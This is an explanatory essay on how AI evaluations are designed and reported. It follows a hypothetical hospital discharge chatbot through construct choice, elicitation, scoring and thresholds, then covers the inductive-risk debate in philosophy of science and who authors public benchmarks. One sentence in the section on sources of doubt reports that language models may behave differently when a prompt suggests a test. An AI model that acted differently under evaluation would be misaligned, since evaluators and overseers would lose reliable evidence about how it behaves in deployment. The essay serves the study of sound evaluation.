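# Who sets the questions and criteria in AI evaluations, and how remaining uncertainty is reported

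## What does an evaluation of an AI system consist of, and who takes part in it?

An evaluation of an AI system is a planned test or study meant to answer a question about what the system can do, tends to do or causes. Companies evaluate their systems while building them and again before release. Several governments test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Buyers test products before paying for them. Much public discussion of AI progress relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method that lets people compare systems. Evaluation results inform deployment decisions, which are decisions to release, use, restrict or withdraw a system. The person or body with authority over such a decision is the decision-maker.

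An evaluation result often reaches the decision-maker as a single number, and the many choices behind it are easy to forget. To see these choices, suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that explains discharge instructions to patients who are going home, and a company offers one. *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which 40% to 80% of patients forgot or misunderstood such instructions soon after leaving.

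### From a concern to a decision

The hospital has to start with a concern. Its managers may worry about readmissions, its nurses may want to save an hour per shift, and a patient who has gone home before with unfamiliar pills may worry about missing a warning sign. These concerns lead to different tests. The hospital chooses which concern to test because it is the buyer. For a public benchmark, a funder or the researchers who write it often choose, and a regulator may choose for a whole class of products. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define their purpose first because later choices depend on it. Suppose the hospital chooses to focus on patients who go home without knowing what to do.

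The evaluation then needs a construct, the quality that the evaluators want to measure, such as medical competence or honesty. Nobody can observe these qualities directly, so evaluators infer them from things they can observe. The hospital's evaluators could choose the accuracy of the chatbot's explanations or the patient's understanding afterwards, and a chatbot could do well on accuracy and badly on understanding. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct its makers say it measures.

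Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, want evaluators to explicitly define the concept they want to measure, in writing, before they build an instrument to measure it. Their running example is text that demeans social groups, where evaluators must specify which groups and which patterns of language count before they can count instances. They want this to be a separate step partly so that people outside machine learning, such as policymakers and members of affected communities, can dispute the definition, since few of them could dispute a scoring script. Without a written definition, the engineers who build the instrument end up deciding what counts.

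Next, someone chooses the tasks. This might be the hospital's own staff, the company, a benchmark author, or an outside evaluator, meaning an organisation that assesses an AI system it did not develop. A hospital short of time may well use an existing benchmark. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considers this a sensible use of benchmarks, but also warns in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that they cannot meet every objective.

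DischargeSim is a benchmark that tests how well chatbots explain discharge instructions to patients. Yao and colleagues took 49 discharge notes and had a language model play patients who differed in health literacy, education and mood. The chatbot under test leads each simulated patient through six topics from clinical guidelines, including medication, follow-up visits and the symptoms that call for a return to hospital. The simulated patient then takes a multiple-choice exam. Doctoral students in computer science drafted the exam questions, and two nursing professors and a physician revised them. No patients were involved in drafting or revising the questions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that real patients steer conversations towards their own worries, which six fixed topics may not allow.

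Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance in a test. The company knows its product and can spend weeks on the wording of its instructions; an outside evaluator may have days. The difference can matter a good deal. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, researchers had the model GPT-4o rewrite 20 cardiology summaries, once as whole documents and once segment by segment, and collected 60 expert ratings of each version. Experts agreed that the rewritten text was complete in 78% of ratings for whole documents and in 92% for segments. On correctness the order flipped, with 85% for whole documents and 80% for segments. A hospital that demanded 85% on completeness would accept only the segment method, and one that demanded 85% on correctness would accept only the whole-document method. (The gap on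 correctness comes to three ratings out of 60, so nobody should lean on it heavily.)

Scoring criteria are the rules that turn a system's outputs into marks. They include answer keys and rubrics, which describe what a response must contain to earn a given mark. Clinicians might write the rubric for the hospital, and either people or another language model might apply it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the annotator, who prepares the right answers before the test, from the evaluator, who marks the outputs afterwards. A hospital buying a system can therefore hire careful markers and still depend on an answer key that somebody else wrote. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that automatic marking can push evaluators towards constructs that are easy to score by machine.

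A threshold is a result that someone chooses in advance to trigger a decision or a stricter safeguard. The hospital chose 90%. A regulator could have imposed the figure instead, or the company could have proposed it, but whoever sets it has to judge how much harm is tolerable.

Finally, someone writes the report, and a hospital committee reads it and makes a decision. The writer chooses which figures go in the summary and how much uncertainty to disclose. Keller, Steed and Bergman observe in a CAISI post, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, that some presentations of benchmark results omit even error bars.

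One party can make nearly all of these choices. Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, built a chatbot that explains discharge notes and designed its evaluation. They trained it by rewarding it whenever a simulated patient did well on a comprehension test. A single model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the training questions, simulated the patient and marked the conversations. Jang and colleagues also ran a trial in which people recruited from a university learned about a discharge note from the chatbot, an expert or a non-expert, and then took a test. The chatbot taught better than the non-experts. None of this is improper, since developers have to test what they build, but a hospital that relied on these results would be accepting the developers' choice of what to measure along with their product.

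### One changed choice

Suppose the hospital's evaluators run 200 test conversations. Each should cover six topics, so the chatbot can earn 1,200 marks. It earns 1,128, which is 94%, and passes the 90% threshold.

One scoring rule now changes, while the conversations and the threshold stay the same. A conversation counts as a success only if the chatbot tells the patient which symptoms mean they should return to hospital. The chatbot left these symptoms out in 36 conversations, so its success rate is 82% and it fails.

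Both rules are reasonable. A benchmark author who wants one comparable figure would naturally default to a plain average. An emergency nurse, or a patient who once returned for care too late, would probably insist on the warning signs.

Something similar happens in the DischargeSim results. The language model that served as judge gave GPT-4o 3.98 for language and delivery and gave Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model, 3.32. GPT-4o also scored higher on empathy and personal attention. But simulated patients who had talked to Llama 3.1-8B answered 77.3% of the exam questions correctly, against 71.9% for GPT-4o. A buyer's choice between the two would therefore depend on whether they cared more about manner or comprehension. With 49 notes and five to ten questions on each, chance may account for some of the gap in exam results, but the two criteria do not measure the same thing.

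In a participatory evaluation, people whom the system affects, such as nurses and patients, help choose the questions or criteria. Keller and colleagues write that researchers and developers typically involve the public very little. If a hospital does consult its patients about the criteria, they may disagree. Some may want every warning spelled out, while others may find a long list frightening. The hospital can then use an aggregation rule, such as an average or a majority vote, to combine their judgements into one result. Or it can run a pluralistic evaluation, which keeps the differing judgements visible instead of reducing them to one standard.

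### Capability, behaviour, use and risk

The 200 conversations amount to a capability test. They measure what the chatbot can do when evaluators set it a task and try to get good work out of it. A test of behaviour, or propensity evaluation, measures how likely a system is to act in a certain way. The chatbot may be able to tell a patient that the discharge note does not contain the answer, but seldom do so. A hospital could have a capability score of 94% and still not know how often the chatbot tells patients this.

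A study of people using an AI system measures what happens to them. Such studies treat the system as an intervention and usually compare its users with people who manage by other means, such as an internet search. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports one such study, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would. When the researchers gave the scenarios straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

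The transcripts help explain the drop. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may well be better at drawing information out of people. Finding out would take another study of users, because a higher score on a medical exam would not settle the question.

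A risk assessment combines several kinds of evidence. For the chatbot, it would include the test scores, the results of any trial with patients, and facts that no test of the chatbot provides: how many patients will use it, whether a nurse phones them the next day, and how much harm a missed warning can cause. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards institute that houses CAISI, describes a four-stage method an organisation can use to assemble such evidence around its own objectives. Developers of frontier models publish their own version, called a risk report, in which they argue how dangerous their models are and present the evidence. These reports involve the same chain of choices, but the concern might be that a model could help with a cyberattack, and the decision might be whether to release it at all. A developer's tests will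 not necessarily suit a hospital. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that companies that build models may need different evaluations from companies that deploy them.

### Five sources of doubt

Residual uncertainty is the doubt about the question that remains after the evaluation. For the hospital, it has five sources: too few tasks, faulty scoring, weak elicitation, poor construct validity, and differences between the test conditions and actual use.

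Two hundred conversations are only a sample. Another 200 would have produced a somewhat different score, and an error that occurs once in a thousand conversations would most likely appear in neither batch. Evaluators can calculate beforehand how many tasks they need to detect a difference of a given size, which is called a power analysis, but every extra task costs money.

Scoring goes wrong when the answer key contains errors or the marker misapplies it. Yao and colleagues checked their automatic judge against a nurse and a physician, who compared pairs of outputs and said which they preferred. The judge matched the clinicians' preferences in a respectable 79.6% of cases. The clinicians agreed with each other in only 85.7%, so their preferences were not an entirely reliable standard.

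Weak elicitation makes a system look less able than it is. As a result, a hospital may pass up a system worth buying, or someone testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities may be falsely reassured. Evaluators can also make a system look more able than it is by adjusting their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, which is why the International Network recommends keeping the two sets of questions apart.

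Poor construct validity is harder to see, because the test can still be well run and its numbers precise. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, describes a study of 195 health questions from a public forum, in which health professionals preferred a chatbot's answer to a physician's in 78.6% of their evaluations. The raters were not patients, the chatbot's answers were much longer, and the study did not measure anyone's health, so the result does not show that the chatbot helps patients.

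Bean and colleagues found a gap between test and use, and simulated patients do not close it. When they replaced their participants with language models, the models did better than the real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, gave the same discharge summaries to 99 people and to four more recent models that played patients. On factual questions, every model's answers were closer to those of people with a college degree than to those of people without one, and all the models chose "I don't know" too rarely. A hospital that relied on simulated patients would therefore learn least about the people who most need the explanation.

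Careful work reduces these doubts without removing them. The hospital can test more conversations, but not with patients it has yet to admit. It can check its rubric against expert opinion, but experts will disagree on some cases. Wallach and colleagues point out that an abstract construct has no agreed true value to compare a test with. A test that is valid in one setting also needs to be checked again in the next. Language models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, output that doesn't mention testing does not rule this out. A trial with the hospital's own patients would answer more than any of the tests above, but it would still describe only the patients and the version of the chatbot at the time of the trial.

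## Can experts choose evaluation criteria without making value judgements?

Some doubt will remain however carefully the hospital tests its chatbot, and somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether a specialist can make such a decision on technical grounds alone. They distinguish epistemic values, such as accuracy and simplicity, which help people find out what is true, from moral, social and political values. According to the value-free ideal, only epistemic values should influence the step from evidence to conclusion. Few people object to moral values guiding which topics scientists study or what they may do to the people in their experiments. The best-known objection to the ideal is the argument from inductive risk. The philosopher Carl Hempel used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting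 or rejecting a hypothesis.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compares a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. Most people would demand more certainty about the drug, for moral reasons. Statistical conventions do not remove the judgement. Researchers who test at the 5% level accept a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real effect, and someone has to decide that this rate is tolerable.

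Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with most of this but concluded that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a veterinarian wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence that the batch is safe might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict from the laboratory can suit both. Jeffrey would have the laboratory tell both of them the probability that the batch is free of live virus and let each decide. Similarly, one buyer might use a chatbot to explain hospital discharge instructions and another might use it to explain the rules of a board game, and one pass mark would hardly suit both.

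Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which also requires a judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence yields probabilities, and that it looked nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

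### A rule for release

Jeffrey assumed that a rational person chooses the action with the best expected value. To apply this to a deployment decision, let p be the probability that a system is unsafe, H the loss from releasing an unsafe system, and D the loss from holding back a safe one. Releasing has an expected loss of p × H, and holding back has an expected loss of (1 − p) × D. Releasing therefore has the lower expected loss when p is below D/(D+H).

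Suppose two committees read the same test results and agree that p, the probability that the system is unsafe, is 5%. One committee thinks releasing an unsafe system would be 9 times as bad as holding back a safe one, and the other thinks it would be 99 times as bad.

| Judgement of harm | Highest acceptable p | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of holding back | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
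| H = 9D | 10% | 0.45D | 0.95D | Release |
| H = 99D | 1% | 4.95D | 0.95D | Hold back |

The committees agree on all the facts but reach opposite decisions. When p is 5%, the two choices have the same expected loss if H is 19 times D, and no test of the system can show whether H is more or less than 19 times D.

The rule ignores who bears each loss, among other things. If the hospital holds back a safe chatbot, the company loses a sale and some patients go without a clear explanation. If it releases an unsafe one, the patient who misses a warning sign suffers the harm. Adding these losses together treats them as interchangeable, and a company that counted only its own would set a much lower H than a patient would. H also grows with use. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) defines risk in terms of what people value, and notes that an untested diagnostic model puts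 more at stake when it is used on many patients than on one.

The rule also allows only two options, whereas a real hospital could start with one ward or have a nurse phone every patient the next day. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) identifies three trade-offs that anyone setting an acceptable level of risk has to make: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to count the cost of precautions, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these. The formula covers the first but leaves out the second.

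The formula assumes that p is known. Someone who has no idea what p is might use the minimax rule, which minimises the worst possible loss. When H is greater than D, both committees would hold the system back under this rule, however small p is. Jeffrey thought the rule far too pessimistic for general use. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but said nobody had explained when. Choosing a decision rule therefore partly means choosing how cautious to be.

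### Judgements that decision-makers do not see

Jeffrey's division of labour works only if the probability given to the physician is free of value judgements. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that it often isn't, because scientists also risk error when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her evidence comes from studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

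The researchers first had to choose a significance level. A strict level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, which leads to weak regulation and harm to public health. A lax level does the reverse and costs industry money. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but even a two-year study of 200 rats costs about $3 million, according to Douglas.

Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published an influential study in 1978 that reported tumours in the livers of female rats. A pathologist re-read the study's slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three readings gave different tumour counts. The seven pathologists disagreed on how to classify some slides, so they voted, and four votes out of seven counted as consensus. Their reading lowered the estimate of risk, and the state of Maine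 relaxed its regulation. Blinding the pathologists to the doses would not have fully solved the problem, because most of the borderline cases came from rats on the two higher doses, whose livers showed other damage that a pathologist would recognise.

Finally, the scientists had to interpret the counts. Some assumed that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, and others assumed that no dose is entirely safe. With 50 rats in each group, the study was too small to detect an extra cancer in one rat out of a hundred, so it could not show which assumption was right. Countries that assumed a safe dose set their limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

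Douglas argues that values help determine how much evidence is enough but do not count as evidence themselves, so scientists may not believe whatever they like. Values matter little where error is very unlikely or would affect nobody outside the field.

The people who mark an AI system's outputs are in much the same position as the pathologists. The hospital's chatbot failed 36 of its 200 conversations under the stricter scoring rule. Suppose that in 18 of those it named no symptoms but gave a vague warning, such as advice to call if anything felt wrong. A marker who accepted vague warnings would count 182 successes, raising the score from 82% to 91%, and the chatbot would pass the 90% threshold. A committee that sees only the percentage would not know that the marker had made this choice.

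Wallach and colleagues describe a similar choice in their example of text that demeans social groups. Sociolinguists are good at identifying linguistic patterns, members of the groups have relevant experience, and crowdworkers are probably cheapest. An evaluator has to choose among them before anyone counts the patterns. The scoring rule in the example then adds up the occurrences of each pattern. Even this simple sum gives the same weight to a comparison with an animal and a comparison with a disease.

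### Norms inside neutral-looking tests

Some tests contain an unstated standard of good behaviour. A descriptive test records how a system behaves, while a normative test marks that behaviour against a view of how the system ought to behave. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) gives two examples of single figures that hide differing judgements. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reported a "win rate" that merged many people's preferences into one number. An Anthropic paper from the same year combined helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into one accuracy score. A buyer who cares far more about honesty than helpfulness cannot tell from the combined score how the model did on each.

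Johnson's alternative compares the distribution of a model's answers with that of people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. On a question about not wanting homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of people in the Netherlands. The benchmark does not mark either answer as correct, but someone still had to choose the survey and write the prompts. PaLM, an older Google model, responded differently when asked how "unimportant" religion was in its life than when asked how "important" it was, and Johnson accepts that no way of asking is neutral.

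Choosing a construct involves values too, though inductive risk may be the wrong explanation for this. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) extends the argument to definitions of artificial general intelligence. It argues that social and political values should influence which definition people accept, because a definition that favours certain goals or tasks can have large social effects. But a definition is not true or false the way a claim about a vaccine is, so it is hard to see what the risk of error would be. Values affect the choice more directly, because a definition determines what people will look for.

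Defenders of the value-free ideal can accept that values guide the choice of criteria, as they already accept for the choice of research topics. In *Sisyphean science*, Menon and Stegenga (2023) discuss two researchers who measure poverty, one in absolute terms and one relative to other people's incomes. The two contradict each other only if both claim to have measured poverty as such. Similarly, a company could report "accuracy of explanations" and a patient group could report "patients' understanding", and both could be right. A hospital would still have to decide which result to act on.

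### Can careful reporting keep values out?

Philosophers of science have moved towards the view that values influence every stage of research, a shift that Stamenkovic (2024) calls the "value-laden turn". The ideal of value-free science still has able defenders. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, notes that some authors take this ideal to mean only that scientists should avoid value judgements, while others take it to mean that scientists can avoid them as well.

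Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that experts can choose criteria without making value judgements if they hedge their findings. Instead of choosing one reading of the slides, one significance level or one model of the dose, scientists can carry out the analysis under each and report the range of results. If probabilities are too uncertain, they can report what is possible, and if even that is unclear, they can say so. Betz's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors are guided to express each finding according to how much is known, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution.

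Douglas gives a newer form of Rudner's objection, arguing that a scientist must still judge whether the statement of uncertainty is itself accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening the statement until it is as secure as the fact that coal burns, which no decision-maker worries about getting wrong.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) similarly recommend that researchers using benchmarks state the conclusion they want to draw from a score, list the assumptions it requires, gather evidence for and against each assumption, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The hospital's evaluators might then report only that the chatbot gave specific warnings in 82% of 200 simulated conversations, without concluding whether it is safe.

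Betz seems right that experts can often avoid giving a verdict, but hedged findings can become useless. If the evaluators said only that p lies between 0.5% and 20%, neither the first committee, with its limit of 10%, nor the second, with its limit of 1%, could decide. Menon and Stegenga raise this objection themselves. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, goes further and concludes that advisers must make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. Betz also concedes that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, so somebody has to decide which ones are worth the effort.

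Menon and Stegenga defend a more modest position. They grant that science cannot be entirely free of values, and that it might be worse if it were, but they want scientists to act as if it should be value-free. In practice, scientists would try to remove the points at which people with different values would draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. One way to do this is to gather more evidence. If further tests brought p down from 5% to 0.5%, both committees would release the system. But those tests take time and money, and while they run the hospital is holding back a system that may be safe. Whether the tests are worth the delay and expense depends on D.

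### Who has the authority to choose?

One argument for having specialists choose the criteria is that they have knowledge the choice requires. Few patients know which missed symptom is most likely to kill, or how many conversations it takes to find a rare error, and a test written without that knowledge may measure very little. Some of this knowledge is hard to write down. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Quantification* that professional expertise includes perceptual skills refined through experience.

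Specialists can also apply the same criteria to every product, whoever sells it. Opening up the choice of criteria may mostly help those with the money to take part. For example, the paper industry had a stake in dioxin regulation and asked for the 1990 reading. Leaving criteria to specialists can still be democratic, since an elected body can appoint and replace them. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) lists expert groups among the possible sources of legitimate thresholds, alongside democratic institutions and deliberation that centres affected groups.

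*Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) discusses an argument by the philosophers Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt that the value-free ideal has served three purposes: keeping science aimed at truth, making results usable by people who do not share the scientists' values, and giving science broad legitimacy. Anyone who abandons the ideal should explain how else to secure those purposes, or why they no longer matter.

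One reason to give the public a say in the criteria is that expertise does not settle how to weigh one harm against another. Medical training teaches a doctor how often a symptom leads to an emergency, but not how many confused patients are as bad as one missed emergency, and patients will live with the answer. Betz defends the value-free ideal because he thinks democratic institutions, not a handful of experts, should set collective goals. If experts cannot keep values out of the criteria, that principle seems to give the public a claim over which values go in. Menon and Stegenga attribute a similar view to the philosopher Andrew Schroeder, who holds that where values must influence science, they should be representative democratic ones.

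Involving a wider range of people might also make evaluations more accurate. Menon and Stegenga note that men dominated the study of primates until the 1970s, and that these men's assumptions led to mistaken theories about female reproductive strategies. Similarly, a patient sent home with unfamiliar pills may know of a failure that no clinician has thought to test for.

These arguments are partly about different choices. Specialists have the better claim to judge whether a method measures what it should, and the public to judge which errors matter most. Unfortunately, a single marking rule can settle both, as happened with the vague warnings. Delacroix and colleagues describe harder cases, where the doubt comes from contested interpretation rather than missing data. For example, a physician who suspects domestic abuse has to decide what to write down, and a percentage would not settle it.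 Delacroix and colleagues propose that professional communities work out together how AI systems should express such doubts, and suggest that in healthcare this could include ethicists and patient advocates as well as physicians.

### Participation or disclosure?

If the argument from inductive risk is sound, somebody must weigh the consequences of error, but it does not follow that the public should do so. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make, and hoped that a "science of ethics" would determine which ones they ought to make. He was calling for disclosure, and perhaps for more experts. Douglas gives the task to the scientists who make the choices. The case for public participation needs a further premise about democracy or fairness, for instance that people who bear a risk should have a say in how much of it is acceptable. Many people would accept such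 a premise, but it needs its own defence.

Disclosure can help a lot when readers can redo the calculation. If the evaluators publish p and the assumptions behind it, each committee can apply its own H and D. If they publish the transcripts, a patient group can count the vague warnings as failures and arrive at 82%. Disclosure works less well as the number of choices grows. Ten choices with two reasonable options each give 1,024 possible analyses, and deciding which of them to publish is another choice.

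Disclosure cannot make up for an early choice that determined which data exist. If the hospital tested only the accuracy of the explanations, nobody can work out afterwards whether patients understood them. This is a good reason to debate definitions early, as Wallach and colleagues propose. If affected people are entitled to any say over the construct and the tasks, they need it before the test begins.

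## Who writes the public benchmarks, and how does that shape the scores?

Other people choose what a public benchmark measures, write its tasks and decide how to mark them before a hospital or regulator reads a score. Funders have influenced these choices from the beginning. According to *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), government funders brought benchmarking into machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a slump in support for the field, because they wanted to know better what their grants were buying.

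### How a benchmark comes to be used

Benchmarks usually start with a group of researchers, who can get their questions in several ways. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 articles, found that 43.3% of the benchmarks contained tasks their authors wrote by hand, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 31.2% included tasks generated by a language model. Many used more than one of these sources. Because data is reused, a question can end up in a benchmark that its writer has never heard of. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reports that it is often hard to trace who made a benchmark's data, when and how.

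Next, whoever hosts a ranking decides which systems may enter and under what conditions. Developers test their models and choose which scores to publish. Journalists repeat the scores, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that this helps keep the same rankings in circulation. Some scores also matter legally, because, as Eriksson and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in identifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

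Companies can come to submit most of the results on a benchmark that academics wrote. Researchers at Princeton University created SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix faults in real software. Academics submitted the first results, and companies began submitting theirs in mid-2024. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that 65% of those submitting results to the SWE-bench Verified ranking came from industry.

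Developers largely choose which scores to publish. They share no common set of benchmarks, and according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), they tend to publish scores that show their own models' strengths. Two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no published score on GPQA Diamond, a widely used science test, and outsiders can't tell whether the developers never ran it or ran it and didn't publish the result.

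Even where developers' benchmarks overlap, they may all leave out the same thing. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which introduces a test of software specification, surveyed 39 model releases from six developers over the year to October 2026. The releases reported 26 public coding benchmarks, 24 of which tell the model what the software should do and check whether it does it. None of the 26 describes a task in which the model must judge whether the requirement is sensible. A good programmer would sometimes object to a bad specification, but none of these benchmarks gives a model credit for doing so.

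### Who the authors are

Before chatbots became popular, a few institutions already supplied much of the data used in machine learning research. Koch and colleagues traced 43,140 uses of datasets in machine learning papers and found that datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of those uses. Some of the datasets were used to train models as well as test them, so the figure doesn't cover benchmarks alone. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets were funded solely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. One of the four, MS-Celeb-1M, was later withdrawn amid a privacy controversy.

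More recent evidence points the same way. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, studied 134 openly available benchmarks for language models and attributed 83% of benchmark output to the United States, China and the United Kingdom. They also gave each benchmark an influence score:

influence = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + GitHub stars)

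GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and a star is roughly a bookmark. Researchers divided each benchmark's score equally among its authors' institutions and found that one institution held about 31% of all influence and three held nearly half. By comparison, the most prolific model developer had made about 17% of the models in their sample.

These numbers are rough. Cebrian and colleagues asked a language model to name each author's institution from the author's name, the paper's title and the year. One of the ten best-connected institution entries in their network is "Unknown / unlisted". Their source also favours well-documented projects in English, so it probably misses regional work.

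English dominates the content too. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) found English in 45 of 56 medical benchmarks and Chinese in 17, while Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese and Russian each appeared in only a handful. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks that together cover 219 languages. It found that 56% of the pairings of a dataset with a language used text translated from English. Translation is cheap, but it carries over the assumptions of the original. For example, a translated test of discharge instructions might check whether patients know to call their pharmacist, even in places where few people have one.

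*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), a position paper from Alibaba, seems to contradict this, since it reports that most non-English benchmarks use original text. Both findings could be right, because an English test translated into 40 languages counts 40 times in the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues but only once in a survey that counts benchmarks.

The number of languages covered understates how unevenly they are tested. The ten best-resourced languages in the audit had tests in a median of 14 kinds of task, while 160 low-resource languages typically had tests in one to three, mostly translation and simple classification. Those languages have almost no safety tests. Researchers created most of the datasets, although sub-Saharan Africa has a larger share of material written from scratch in local languages. Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks include any information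 about the labellers' backgrounds, so readers usually cannot tell whose judgement determined the correct answers.

### Does the test match its label?

Authors also choose the label for what their benchmark measures. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts checked how well benchmark articles supported these labels. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate, because two experts coding the same article agreed only moderately well. As an example of how a test can mislead, the review describes a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score is weak evidence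 of how well a model would handle awkward ones.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and ranked the models on each. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models in a similar order, and should agree more with each other than with a benchmark for something else. Capability benchmarks with the same label often agreed no more with each other than with benchmarks under other labels. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Two benchmark authors can have different but defensible ideas of what "bias" means, so this does not prove that any particular safety benchmark is bad. But a buyer who sees only the word "bias" would not know which idea the score reflects.

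BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. But its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, and Desai and colleagues suggest that it may measure reasoning.

A benchmark can be a valid test of hard problems and still be the wrong test for a buyer. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studied software developers who switched to a newer model and compared the code changes they submitted in the week before its release and the week after. The newer models scored higher on benchmarks, but the gains did not show up in the accepted work. One likely reason is that the older models could already do most of what developers asked, since users mostly bring ordinary problems and not the difficult ones that benchmark authors need to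 tell models apart. Developers also had only a week to change what they asked for.

### Who publishes the scores?

A second source for a score would help readers spot mistakes, but there rarely is one. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. After standardising the names to match results from different sources, it found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party, usually not the developer. Developers were the sole source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, which test whether models can carry out tasks by themselves, and for 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

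In 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%) where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, the scores differed by more than 5%. These groups are a small and perhaps unusual part of the data. Among all pairs with more than one reporting party, 7.2% had a gap that large. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, which could produce a gap of that size on a short test.

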